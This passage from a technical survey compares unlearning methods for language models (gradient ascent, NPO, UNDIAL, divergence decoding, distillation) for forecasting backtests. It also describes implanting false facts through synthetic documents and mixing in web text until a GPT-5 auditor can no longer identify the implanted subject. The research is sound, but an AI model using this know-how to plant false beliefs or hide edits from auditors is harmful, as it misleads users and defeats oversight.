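averaged over the forget set. This is the usual penalty with its sign reversed. Each step lowers Activision's logit with a force of one minus Activision's probability, and raises each rival's logit with a force equal to that rival's probability. The force on Activision is therefore only 0.156 at the start, when the model knows the deal best, and it approaches 1 as the name disappears from the model's answers. The rivals don't gain evenly either. Zynga's logit rises faster than Sega's, so long training would leave the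 toy model almost certain of Zynga, for no good reason.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = \log P_\theta(y \mid x) - \lambda \log P_\theta(y_r \mid x_r)$$

Here $y_r$ is the correct answer to a retained question $x_r$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retained questions count. The first term has the same effect on the Activision question as gradient ascent. The second term acts on questions such as "Who bought NetSuite?", where the gradient raising Oracle's logit has size $\lambda$ times one minus Oracle's probability. With $\lambda = 1$ and Oracle at 99 per cent, that is only 0.01, so the second term repairs damage more than it prevents it.

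Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss whose push fades. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left[\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)}\right]^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The logits move in the same directions as under gradient ascent, but every force shrinks or grows by the factor

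$$W = \frac{2P_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{P_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + P(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

This factor is 1 at the start and approaches zero as the edited model's probability falls far below the original's. With a very small $\beta$ the factor hardly changes, so NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

The fourth method has a fixed end point. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, take the original model's logits, subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the token to forget, and train the model to reproduce the resulting probabilities:

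$$\tilde{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell_P - \gamma e_y), \qquad L_{\text{UNDIAL}} = -\sum_v \tilde{p}_v \log P_\theta(v \mid x)$$

The vector $e_y$ is 1 for the token to forget and 0 for every other token $v$. The force on each logit is the difference between its token's current probability and $\tilde{p}$. This force is zero when the two match and reverses if training overshoots.

The table gives the downward force on Activision's logit at three stages, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$.

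| Activision's probability | 84.4% | 21.2% | 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.156 | 0.788 | 0.987 |
| NPO | 0.156 | 0.316 | 0.030 |
| UNDIAL | 0.632 | 0 | −0.199 |

UNDIAL stops at the right place here because $\gamma = 3$ happens to be the right shift, but a researcher without a retrained model wouldn't know which $\gamma$ to choose. The basic version also lowers the probability of every token in the forget text, including words such as "in" and "bought". Dong and colleagues tried a variant that applies the loss only to nouns and names, which seems the natural choice for acquisitions.

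### Why gradient ascent damages other abilities

Training that lowers Activision's logit also affects other prompts, because they depend on the same weights. Once Activision's probability is close to zero, lowering the logit further hardly affects that answer, but the weights keep changing. Zhang and colleagues show this in a simple linear classifier, where each step on an already forgotten example moves the weights by roughly the same amount as the step before. This also shifts the output for any input that resembles the forgotten one. For a language model, "In 2022 Oracle will probably buy" is such an input, and training continues to disturb the model's answer to it long after the Activision answer has gone.

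They also prove that in a two-class version of this model, if the examples have little in common, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In a long NPO run, a hundredfold increase in steps therefore adds a roughly fixed distance.

Their experiments with Llama-2-7B on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, follow the same pattern. When the task was to forget 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent and gradient difference came closest to the retrained model after six steps, then quickly got worse. With longer training, gradient ascent produced gibberish. A researcher would have to stop at the right moment, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict it. When the task was to forget 10 per cent, only NPO with a retain loss stayed acceptably close to the retrained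 model. Its wrong answers were fluent sentences in the same style as the correct ones.

Adding a moderate retain loss to NPO protected other knowledge and, surprisingly, also made the forgetting more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the fact. For acquisitions, the model would then still reply with a plausible company name.

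NPO delays the damage, but Dong and colleagues found that it can still occur. When they trained for longer with NPO on MUSE, a benchmark that includes news articles, the model forgot nothing for a while, forgot briefly, and then collapsed. They also tested GPT-Neo, a model with only 125 million weights, on text it had memorised, and measured how closely its free writing resembled human writing. The original model scored 0.718. At settings that removed roughly half of the memorised text, the scores were 0.685 with NPO, 0.674 with UNDIAL and 0.119 with gradient ascent. At the next higher setting, NPO fell to 0.026, while UNDIAL still scored 0.437 with a $\gamma$ ten times as large.

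The gradient ascent model that wrote so badly still averaged 48.9 per cent on six question-answering tests, against 50.3 for the original. A multiple-choice exam alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

### Distilling the corrected model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Merchant and Levy use it to move the effect of divergence decoding into the large model's weights. The teacher is the frozen original model with the linear correction from the two small models. The student starts as a copy of the original model, with logits $\ell_\theta$, and minimises

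$$L = T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\ell_\theta}{T}\right)\,\Big\|\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat{\ell}_Q}{T}\right)\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum of each student probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the teacher's. In the toy example with α = 1.5 and $T = 1$, the teacher gives Zynga 57.6 per cent and Activision and Sega 21.2 per cent each. The divergence starts at 0.91 and reaches zero when the student gives the same probabilities. A temperature $T$ above 1 makes unlikely tokens count for more, and the factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller slopes that result.

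Like UNDIAL, distillation has a fixed end point, but UNDIAL subtracts the same $\gamma$ for every fact, whereas here the small models determine the shift for each token. The student also learns their mistakes. If $\alpha$ was too large, the student learns to forget too much, and correcting it takes another round of training.

Merchant and Levy distilled on the forget set with no retain loss. Before training, they measured which layers the loss would change most. The gradients were largest in the middle layers, where earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge, so they argue that distillation does more than patch the final layer. Their argument is reasonable, but the measurement only shows where training acts. Checking whether the fact is gone requires a relearning test.

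The student learns from the teacher's probabilities only at positions in the distillation text. Questions that already name Activision would therefore be as weak for distillation as they are for training the small models.

### The 2026 comparison on TOFU

Merchant and Levy compared these methods on the same TOFU task, forgetting 20 invented authors.

| | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
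|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Distilled divergence decoding | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Linear divergence decoding, α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

All the forgetting scores are close to the retrained model's, so the privacy score separates the methods best. Gradient ascent forgets roughly the right amount on average, but its lower privacy score suggests that its individual probabilities are wrong. Distillation keeps most of divergence decoding's advantage but loses some accuracy.

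Merchant and Levy devised the winning method and also tuned the methods they compared it with. They searched eight learning rates, up to $10^{-5}$, and one to ten epochs for the methods that finetune the large model. The learning rate they report for their own distillation, $4 \times 10^{-5}$, is outside that range, so they may have searched more widely for their own method. UNDIAL ranks below gradient ascent in their results, but Dong and colleagues, who invented UNDIAL, found it far better. Both papers may be accurate about their own benchmarks, but neither ranking is neutral because each group was testing its own method.

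TOFU also suits divergence decoding particularly well. The small and large models all learned about TOFU's authors by finetuning on the same question-answer pairs, so what the small models learned closely matches what the large model learned. Gemma 3 27B learned about the Activision deal from news and other text during its original training, whereas the small models learned about it from a few question-answer pairs. The gap between distillation and NPO could therefore be smaller for real acquisitions, or could reverse.

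### When distillation pays for itself

Distillation costs more at first and saves computing later. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running a model. With $N$ weights in the large model and $n$ in each small one, Merchant and Levy put the cost of distillation at $6N + 4n$ per training token. Steering with the small models costs an extra $4n$ for every token the system handles afterwards. The two costs are equal when the number of those tokens reaches

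$$I = \frac{(6N + 4n)\,e\,d}{4n}$$

where $d$ is the number of tokens in the forget set and $e$ the number of epochs. Take a 27B model, two 4B models, three epochs and 20,000 forget tokens, which is about 120 tokens for each of the 168 pairs in the larger acquisition set. With the weights in billions,

$$I = \frac{(6 \times 27 + 4 \times 4) \times 3 \times 20{,}000}{4 \times 4} = 667{,}500$$

The break-even point is therefore about 670,000 generated tokens. At 300 tokens per forecast, that is about 2,200 forecasts, slightly more than the 2,050 a backtest would need to ask about 41 deals 50 times each.

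The true figure is probably higher, because the formula leaves out the compute needed to run the frozen copy of the large model, whose logits the teacher needs. Including it raises the break-even point to 870,000 tokens, unless the researcher saves those logits after the first epoch. Trying ten combinations of temperature and learning rate would multiply the training compute by ten. These numbers support Merchant and Levy's recommendation to use steering for one-off backtests.

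### Training in a false buyer or random wrong answers

Overwriting avoids the instability of gradient ascent because it uses ordinary training. The researcher picks a false answer, $\tilde{y}$, and minimises $-\log P_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$. For example, the question might be "Who bought Activision Blizzard in 2022?" and the false answer "Sony". If the model starts at 95 per cent for Microsoft and 1 per cent for Sony, the first step raises Sony's logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.99 and lowers Microsoft's with one of 0.95. Both gradients shrink as Sony's probability approaches 100 per cent, which keeps training stable, but the model ends up almost certain of a false answer.

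Finetuning may also fail to change the forecast. A model could learn to answer "Sony" to the training question and still answer "Activision Blizzard" when asked what Microsoft might buy.

Training on random wrong answers makes the model uncertain instead of teaching it a single false fact. Suppose the training pairs name Sony, Disney, Amazon and Tencent equally often as the buyer. The model minimises its loss by matching those proportions, so its probability for each of the four companies approaches 25 per cent and its probability for Microsoft approaches zero. The researcher set these probabilities by choosing the training pairs. Including Microsoft in a fifth of the pairs would teach the model to give it a probability of 20 per cent, but the researcher would then have supplied the forecast that the model was supposed to make.

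Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of this in a small classification task with artificial data. They replaced the labels to forget with coin flips and trained on the retain set as well. Of their six methods, this was the only one that failed to get close to the retrained model's predictions on the forgotten examples within 1,200 steps. One likely reason is that the retrained model's predictions on those examples weren't coin flips, because it could still apply what it learned from the rest of the data. Similarly, a forecaster in 2021 would know a good deal about who might buy a games company.

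### Synthetic documents that presuppose the false fact

A more thorough way to overwrite a fact is to train the model on many documents written as if the false replacement were common knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true. Another model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them once. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

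They studied how deeply a model believes such a fact, meaning how far it treats the fact like something it learned in its original training. They tested whether the false fact affected answers to related questions, whether it survived challenges, and whether the model's internal activity resembled its response to true statements. Their 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. None was an acquisition, and the closest group contained false versions of recent events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022.

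The model used these plausible facts in practical tasks and in rough estimates of quantities that depended on them. Telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense made only a slight difference. It usually kept to the false fact through four rounds of argument with another model. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers searched for a pattern of internal activity that would separate false facts from true ones, but the pattern failed to identify three of the five false recent events as false. AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly, did poorly throughout. When false facts were supplied in the prompt instead, the model often abandoned them when challenged.

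*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried a compromise, training a model to accept any facts in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than prompting a model without that training. But under sustained objections, the model still abandoned these facts more easily than models abandoned facts taught through 10,000 training documents each.

The most useful result for the Activision deal from Slocum and colleagues is that training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. They kept the number of training texts at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Eight templates about a false buyer would therefore probably change what the model says about the deal but not its forecasts that depend on the deal. Making the documents realistic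 mattered much less than making them consistent and clear about the fact. Even a notice at the top saying that the document was false did little to stop the model from learning the more plausible facts.

The researchers also tried training on invented conversations. These worked as well as documents when the training loss covered both the user's words and the replies, but less well when it covered only the replies. Merchant and Levy masked the questions when they trained their small models, which could weaken the result, at least for overwriting.

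The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each fact took 20 million tokens of training text, a thousand times the 20,000 in the break-even example. Generating the documents cost around $80 per fact with the model Slocum and colleagues mostly used. Plausible facts generally began to take hold at 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which would cost $4 to $20 to generate.

Without precautions, training on so much text about one subject made the edited models mention the false fact when it wasn't relevant. One model, trained on false trial results for the drug Relyvrio, brought up the drug in advice about careers in health policy. Mixing in web pages and starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker excluded from the training loss both reduced this effect, but some of it remained. A forecaster should therefore check whether a model trained on a false Activision deal mentions Activision too often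 when asked about other games companies.

### Undoing false facts

Overwriting an answer doesn't necessarily erase the old one. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3 8B on false statements about 50 famous people, then tried to make the model unlearn those statements. The training text contained 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person and up to five true facts about unrelated subjects. The researchers tested the model on 1,051 facts about the 50 people before the false training, after it, and after unlearning. They gave the unlearning methods the false passages but no correct facts about those people.

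The original model answered 65.84 per cent correctly. The table gives its accuracy afterwards.

| Unrelated true facts per passage | After false training | After gradient ascent | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46% | 49.32% | 63.12% |
| 2 | 49.35% | 32.73% | 62.80% |
| 5 | 44.45% | 38.03% | 63.91% |

NPO recovered most of the lost accuracy without training on any correct answers, so the true facts must still have been in the weights. Gradient ascent also removed false answers, but mostly replaced them with other wrong ones. In one version of Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, NPO restored 73 per cent of the correct answers lost in the false training, against 21 per cent for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also lost 32 per cent of the correct answers that had survived the false training, compared with about 4 per cent for NPO.

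This is encouraging for NPO but doesn't show that it would restore Gemma's expectations from before the Activision deal. The false facts were the last thing Llama learned, and the researchers confined both the false training and its removal to the same kind of small add-on to the weights. Gemma learned about the deal along with everything else. Recovery failed in another test, where the damage was broader. The researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five famous people, so that every "John", for example, became "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.28 to 30.86 per cent, and no method brought it above 32.41.

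The false statements also reduced accuracy on the same kinds of facts about people the passages never mentioned. Training a model on 41 false buyers could similarly make it less reliable about who bought other companies, which is another reason to keep a third set of deals for testing.

### Traces in the model's activations

Finetuning on one narrow subject also changes how a model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its unfinetuned version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They then compared the two models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally, at the first five tokens and averaged the differences.

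The average difference indicated the training subject. For a model trained on false baking advice, translating the difference into words produced "culinary". When the researchers added a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training documents, even in reply to unrelated requests.

They then asked GPT-5 to identify the subject of each model's finetuning. It got the broad subject right for 91 per cent of the models when given the activation results and five test prompts, and for 39 per cent when given 50 prompts but no activation results. Anyone who has both sets of weights could therefore probably tell that a model had learned something false about Activision.

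The traces are also a practical problem for forecasts, because they appear whatever the prompt is about. In two of three models, cancelling the trace improved predictions of ordinary web text, which suggests the trace was a form of overfitting. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while still implanting the false fact. Adding one part web text to ten parts synthetic documents reduced the traces considerably, and with equal parts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, mixing also weakened the false fact.

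These experiments tested models that had learned something new, so they don't show how strong a trace a removal method would leave. Divergence decoding may have an advantage here, because any bias towards acquisitions that its two small models share should largely cancel out.

### What a false buyer does to a forecast

A model that has learned the wrong buyer will base its forecasts on that outcome instead of treating the outcome as unknown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that owning Activision adds $8 billion to a company's yearly revenue. A well-informed forecaster at the end of 2021 might have given Microsoft a 20 per cent chance of buying it and Sony 5 per cent. The table gives the revenue that each forecast should add, assuming that the models are certain of what they learned.

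| | Microsoft | Sony |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster in 2021 | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Original model | $8 billion | $0 |
| Model trained on Sony as the buyer | $0 | $8 billion |
| Model trained to say that nobody bought Activision | $0 | $0 |

Training the model to name a false buyer reduces the error for Microsoft, from $6.4 billion too high to $1.6 billion too low, but creates an error of $7.6 billion for Sony. Training it to say that Activision stayed independent does less harm, but still replaces a 20 per cent chance with zero.

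Removal is the better aim for a backtest. Steering suits a single study, while distillation suits a team that will run many forecasts or needs a single model to share. If the large model has no smaller relatives to train, NPO with a retain loss is the best-supported alternative, provided the researcher checks the model's written answers for signs of collapse. UNDIAL is safer over long training but needs a good guess at the size of the shift. There is little reason to choose plain gradient ascent.

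Overwriting is useful when the researcher wants the model to accept a particular version of events. A bank might ask how its forecasts would change if Sony had bought Activision, and synthetic documents would be a good way to set that up. The large model could also learn the invented acquisitions needed to calibrate α from such documents.

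## Measuring whether the edit worked

Every edit described so far works by changing the model's logits, but a forecaster reads the model's answers. A researcher can measure an edit's effect at several points between the logits and the answers, and these measurements can give conflicting results for the same edit.

### From one logit to a named company

The simplest measure is the change in one token's logit, $\Delta z = z' - z$, where $z$ is the logit before the edit and $z'$ the logit after it. This change alone may not show whether the edit worked. The table shows two invented edits applied to the three-word example.

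| | Activision | Zynga | Sega | Activision's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before the edit | 5 | 3 | 2 | 84.4% |
| Logits after edit A | 2 | 0 | −1 | 84.4% |
| Logits after edit B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 21.2% |

Edit A lowers Activision's logit by 3, but it lowers both rivals' logits by 3 as well, so Activision's odds relative to either rival stay the same. Edit B doesn't change Activision's logit but raises both rivals' logits by about 3, which divides Activision's odds relative to either rival by about 20.

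Divergence decoding can easily produce shifts like edit A's. The two small models' logits contain different constants, and every corrected logit includes their difference multiplied by α. This shared shift doesn't change the answer, but it would distort an average of raw logit changes over 41 prompts.

Subtracting a rival's logit removes the constant. For the right name $a$ and a rival $b$, the logit difference is

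$$d = z_a - z_b = \log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Measured against Zynga, Activision's difference stays at 2 under edit A and falls from 2 to −1 under edit B.

Even a large fall in this difference can leave the model's top answer unchanged. If the three logits start at 10, 3 and 2, the model gives Activision a probability of 99.9 per cent. Lowering Activision's logit by 6 divides its odds by about 400, but Activision still has 66.5 per cent and remains the top answer. A small fall can also change the top answer. If there are only two names, with logits of 3.1 and 3.0, lowering the first logit by 0.2 makes the second name the top answer, though the first name's probability falls only from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent.

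The choice of rival also affects the result. If an edit makes the model less likely to name any games company, Activision and Zynga may both become less likely while the difference between them stays the same. Comparing Activision with several rivals, including some from other industries, would reveal this.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, add two checks to a measure of this kind. They had language models judge statements and minutes from the US central bank, and scored each judgement as the log-probability of one answer minus that of its opposite. To remove any general preference for one answer, they subtracted the score the model gave when the document was replaced with "N/A". They also asked each question in three wordings and discarded the result if the three scores did not all have the same sign. Someone testing the Activision edit could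 replace "Microsoft" with "N/A". If the model still prefers Activision to Zynga by almost as much, the preference has little to do with Microsoft.

Names of several tokens need a measure that covers the whole name. The length-normalised log-probability of a name $y$ after a prompt $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by the length stops names like "Bright House Networks LLC" from dominating an average over many deals. But it can hide successful forgetting. Suppose the first token of a four-token name has a probability of 1 per cent and each later token has 99 per cent. The model would write the full name less than 1 per cent of the time, but its average log-probability is −1.16, equivalent to 31 per cent per token. A one-token rival with a 20 per cent chance scores −1.61, which looks worse even though the model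 would write it about 20 times as often.

To estimate how often the model will write a name, a researcher should use the sum without dividing by the length, and add the probabilities of alternative names such as "Blizzard". The average is also biased as a way to compare editing methods. SimNPO, one of the methods that Krishnan and colleagues tested, trains the model to lower this average, so it should look better on this measure than on others.

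The share of sampled answers that name the company is the measure closest to what a forecaster sees. It counts the name anywhere in the answer, whereas a probability measured at the start of the answer misses a company that the model lists second. However, a program that searches for the name will also count an answer like "Microsoft is unlikely to buy Activision Blizzard".

This share differs from the model's probability that the purchase will happen, because the forecasting prompt calls for two or three companies and a company can appear without being the most likely one. Suppose the toy model gives Activision 21.2 per cent, Zynga 57.6 and Sega 21.2, and draws two different names in proportion to those figures. Activision then appears in about 56 per cent of the answers. An edited model should therefore name the company as often as a retrained model would under the same prompt, and that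 rate may be far above any sensible estimate of the chance of a deal.

### What the acquisition experiment counted

In the acquisition experiment, Merchant and Levy shifted the large model's logits, had it generate an answer, and counted how often the answer named the acquired company. They don't report logits or probabilities for any company.

The test used the forecasting prompt, which asks for two or three companies the acquirer might buy. Sets A and B took turns as the forget set, so each deal served once as a fact to forget and once as a fact to keep. This helps because a deal that is easy to guess raises the naming rate in both cases.

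The main chart shows the percentage of answers that named the acquired company, with separate bars for forgotten and retained deals and 99 per cent confidence intervals. It covers both the linear rule and the rank rule. Under both rules, the model named the forgotten companies less often. Merchant and Levy call the reduction significant but give no percentages in the text.

The chart shows a gap between forgotten and retained deals, but not how it arose, because there is no bar for the uncorrected model. The correction may have lowered the rate for forgotten deals, raised it for retained ones, or both. The NetSuite example showed how the rate for retained deals can rise when each small model learns only one set. Running the uncorrected model again on all 41 deals would separate the two effects.

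The confidence intervals may also leave out the differences between deals. If so, they would have no width in the extreme case where the model always names half the companies and never names the other half. A 99 per cent interval that allowed for which 41 deals were sampled would extend about 20 points either side of a 50 per cent rate. The reported intervals are good evidence that the correction affected these deals, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for others.

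### Exam scores and airline shares

Merchant and Levy ran MMLU with set B as the forget set. The model had to write out its reasoning before answering, and always chose the most likely next token. Its score fell from 77.94 to 77.58 with the linear rule (α = 2) and to 75.09 with the rank rule (k = 250).

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a score near 78 per cent has a standard error of roughly 0.35 points. The linear rule's loss of 0.36 points could easily be noise, but the rank rule's loss of 2.85 points could not. One likely reason for the larger loss is that the rank rule bars 250 tokens at every step of a long answer. Even if it barred a token the model needed at only one step in 1,000, a 200-token answer would have an 18 per cent chance of being affected.

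These scores show that the corrected model can still reason about academic subjects, but not whether it still knows the games industry or whether its suggestions for companies outside the 41 deals are still sensible.

A second experiment tested whether the correction could change an investment decision. Merchant and Levy asked the model, on behalf of a hedge fund manager, to pick two shares in each of several industries, including airlines. The fortunes of Southwest and United had reversed since the mid-2010s, so they suspected that old reputations influenced the model's choices. They finetuned the forget model on the two airlines' performance from 2014 to 2016 and the retain model on their performance from 2022 to 2024.

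The correction changed how often the model picked Southwest, United and Delta, and Merchant and Levy reasonably conclude that it reduced the bias towards older performance. But the retain model had learned recent results that the forget model hadn't, so the correction both promoted new information and suppressed old information, and the test can't separate the two effects. The baseline also comes from only 30 answers, so a pick rate of 50 per cent would have a 99 per cent confidence interval of about 24 points either side.

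This experiment has no right answer to compare with either, because nobody knows how often a model without the old reports would have picked Southwest. It shows that divergence decoding can influence a choice that depends on many facts, but not that the new choice is the one an unbiased model would make. It also removes old facts in favour of recent ones, whereas a backtest needs to remove recent facts and keep old ones.

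### Why probabilities and written answers disagree

Krishnan and colleagues scored forgetting in OLMo-7B in two ways. They had the edited model answer reworded questions and compared its responses with the true answers. They also showed it a question with its answer, asked whether the pair was true or false, and compared the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

The frequent facts were harder to remove. The model's written answers about them sometimes got worse, but its true-or-false score never fell below 99 per cent, so it could still recognise answers it no longer produced reliably.

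Recognizing an answer is easier than producing one because the question supplies it. The model only has to detect that two names belong together, rather than rank one name above every alternative. Finetuning on question-answer pairs may also change how the model responds to questions while barely changing the association itself. The experiments with invented biographies support this explanation. Gradient ascent and SimNPO reduced the models' ability to answer questions more than their ability to complete the original biographies, and the gap grew with model size. The largest model had only 210 million weights, so this trend justifies testing for the gap in a 27-billion-weight model but can't predict how large it will be.

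The two kinds of score also differ on side effects. After unlearning, OLMo-7B became considerably worse at answering unrelated questions in writing, but its performance did not decline on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of common-sense sentence completion) when the researchers scored them by probability. Merchant and Levy's version of MMLU detects this sort of damage better because the model has to write out its reasoning.

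A true-or-false question would be a hard test for divergence decoding. The small models learned about the Activision deal from ordinary questions and answers, so they may give "True" and "False" similar logits even though one of them has learned about the deal. The correction would then be small, and the answer would depend mostly on the large model's knowledge. The test also needs false statements as controls, such as "Sony agreed to buy Activision Blizzard in January 2022", because a model that answers "True" to everything would otherwise seem to remember every deal.

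A failure on this test wouldn't necessarily invalidate the original forecast. That forecast is sound if the corrected model names Activision as often as a retrained one would. The remaining knowledge could still affect other forecasts, such as one of Microsoft's gaming revenue.

### Asking the same question many times

Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token. This makes a gradual change in probability look abrupt. If the toy model's probability of writing Activision fell from 84.4 to 21.2 per cent, its greedy answer would change from always naming Activision to never naming it. The test would record complete forgetting, even though sampled answers would still start with Activision about a fifth of the time.

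Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what greedy decoding hides. They ask an edited model the same question $k$ times and score the most revealing answer:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

Here $S_j$ measures how far answer $j$ reveals the forgotten fact. If each answer simply either reveals it or doesn't, leak@$k$ is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers does. To estimate this reliably, they generate $n = 200$ answers per question, count the number $c$ that reveal the fact, and calculate

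$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of 200 answers are revealing, a random sample of $k$ of those answers has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one revealing answer when $k = 1$, and a 44 per cent chance when $k = 50$.

The researchers tested Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and used another model to judge whether each answer implied the true one. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one answer did, with answers sampled at a temperature of 1 and no tokens excluded.

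| | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 43.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Retrained model | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 |

The gap between NPO and the retrained model grows from 3.7 points after one answer to 12.3 points after 128. The rates also differ greatly between questions. About a quarter of the questions produced no true answer in 128 attempts, but every question would almost certainly have produced at least one if NPO revealed each answer with the same probability of 20.6 per cent. An average over a list of deals could likewise combine some that appear constantly in the model's answers with others that no longer appear.

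Leaks often depend on a single early token. In one example, the model rarely began its answer with the first digit of the forgotten number, but when it did, it assigned high probability to the remaining digits. Similarly, a model that rarely begins its answer with "Activision" should still be likely to continue with "Blizzard" when it does.

A researcher should measure naming rates with the sampling settings that the backtest will use, because these settings affect how much leakage rises with repeated attempts. Many programs use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.2$, only the top token is left whenever its probability is 20 per cent or more, so the model behaves almost as it would under greedy decoding. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with more attempts with $p = 0.2$, even at a temperature of 1, but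 it rose clearly with $p = 1$, even at a temperature of 0.2.

Reisizadeh and colleagues designed RULE to make leakage as low as possible. It repeatedly samples answers from the model during training and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. Minimising leakage suits private data, where one leak may be too many. For a forecaster, RULE's 4.1 per cent looks like over-unlearning, since the retrained model reached 62.2 per cent without having seen the authors to be forgotten. Even BLUR-NPO falls below the retrained model at every point in the table.

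A news question from the same paper shows how a model can "leak" a fact it never learned. The correct answer is 669, the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The NPO model's greedy answer was unrelated text, but at least one of its 64 sampled answers contained 669. One of the retrained model's sampled answers also contained it. That model had never seen the article, but a number close to 666 is easy to guess.

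In their follow-up, Merchant and Levy ran a version of this test on TOFU. The distilled form of divergence decoding matched the retrained model, and they describe the linear and rank rules as competitive. A forecaster needs this comparison because it uses the retrained model as the standard instead of zero. The result supports their view that distillation does more than suppress the most likely answer, at least for TOFU's invented authors.

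### The score that ignorance should get

No version of Gemma has been retrained without the acquisitions, so a researcher has to estimate how often a model not trained on them would name each company. Arunkumar and colleagues show why chance can be a misleading starting point for that estimate.

In one test, models were given only a date and had to say whether the first published estimate of US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2 per cent. The test covered 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen strong quarter than to a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

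| | Could it have seen the outcomes? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rule using only earlier growth | No | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, with a cutoff before each quarter | No | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | 47 of 100 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 99 of 100 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Most | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | Most | 0.83 |

The 2011 version of ChronoGPT scored about 0.6 on the 53 quarters after its cutoff, whose outcomes it could not have known. The 2015 version scored 0.66 on the 37 quarters after its cutoff and 0.60 on those before. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to general leanings about dates and periods that happen to match the outcomes. Strong and weak quarters come in long runs, so a model that leans towards one answer for a whole period can be right about many quarters in it.

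Qwen2.5-1.5B's score of 0.66 looks like very weak evidence of memory when compared with 0.64 rather than with chance. Mistral-7B's score is more convincing. After the researchers corrected for making seven comparisons, six of the seven modern models still beat the version of ChronoGPT with a cutoff before each quarter, but none reliably beat the 2024 version.

Another question failed altogether as a test of memory. It stated that the central bank had changed interest rates on a certain date and asked for the direction. DatedGPT versions that could not have learned the direction still scored 0.79 on 31 rate changes. Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't identify what produced this score, and drew no conclusion about memory from the question.

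Letting the model decline to answer changes the baseline. In the Kodak query described earlier, the permitted answers were "up", "down" and "unknown". *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* defines the strength of recall as

$$P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}$$

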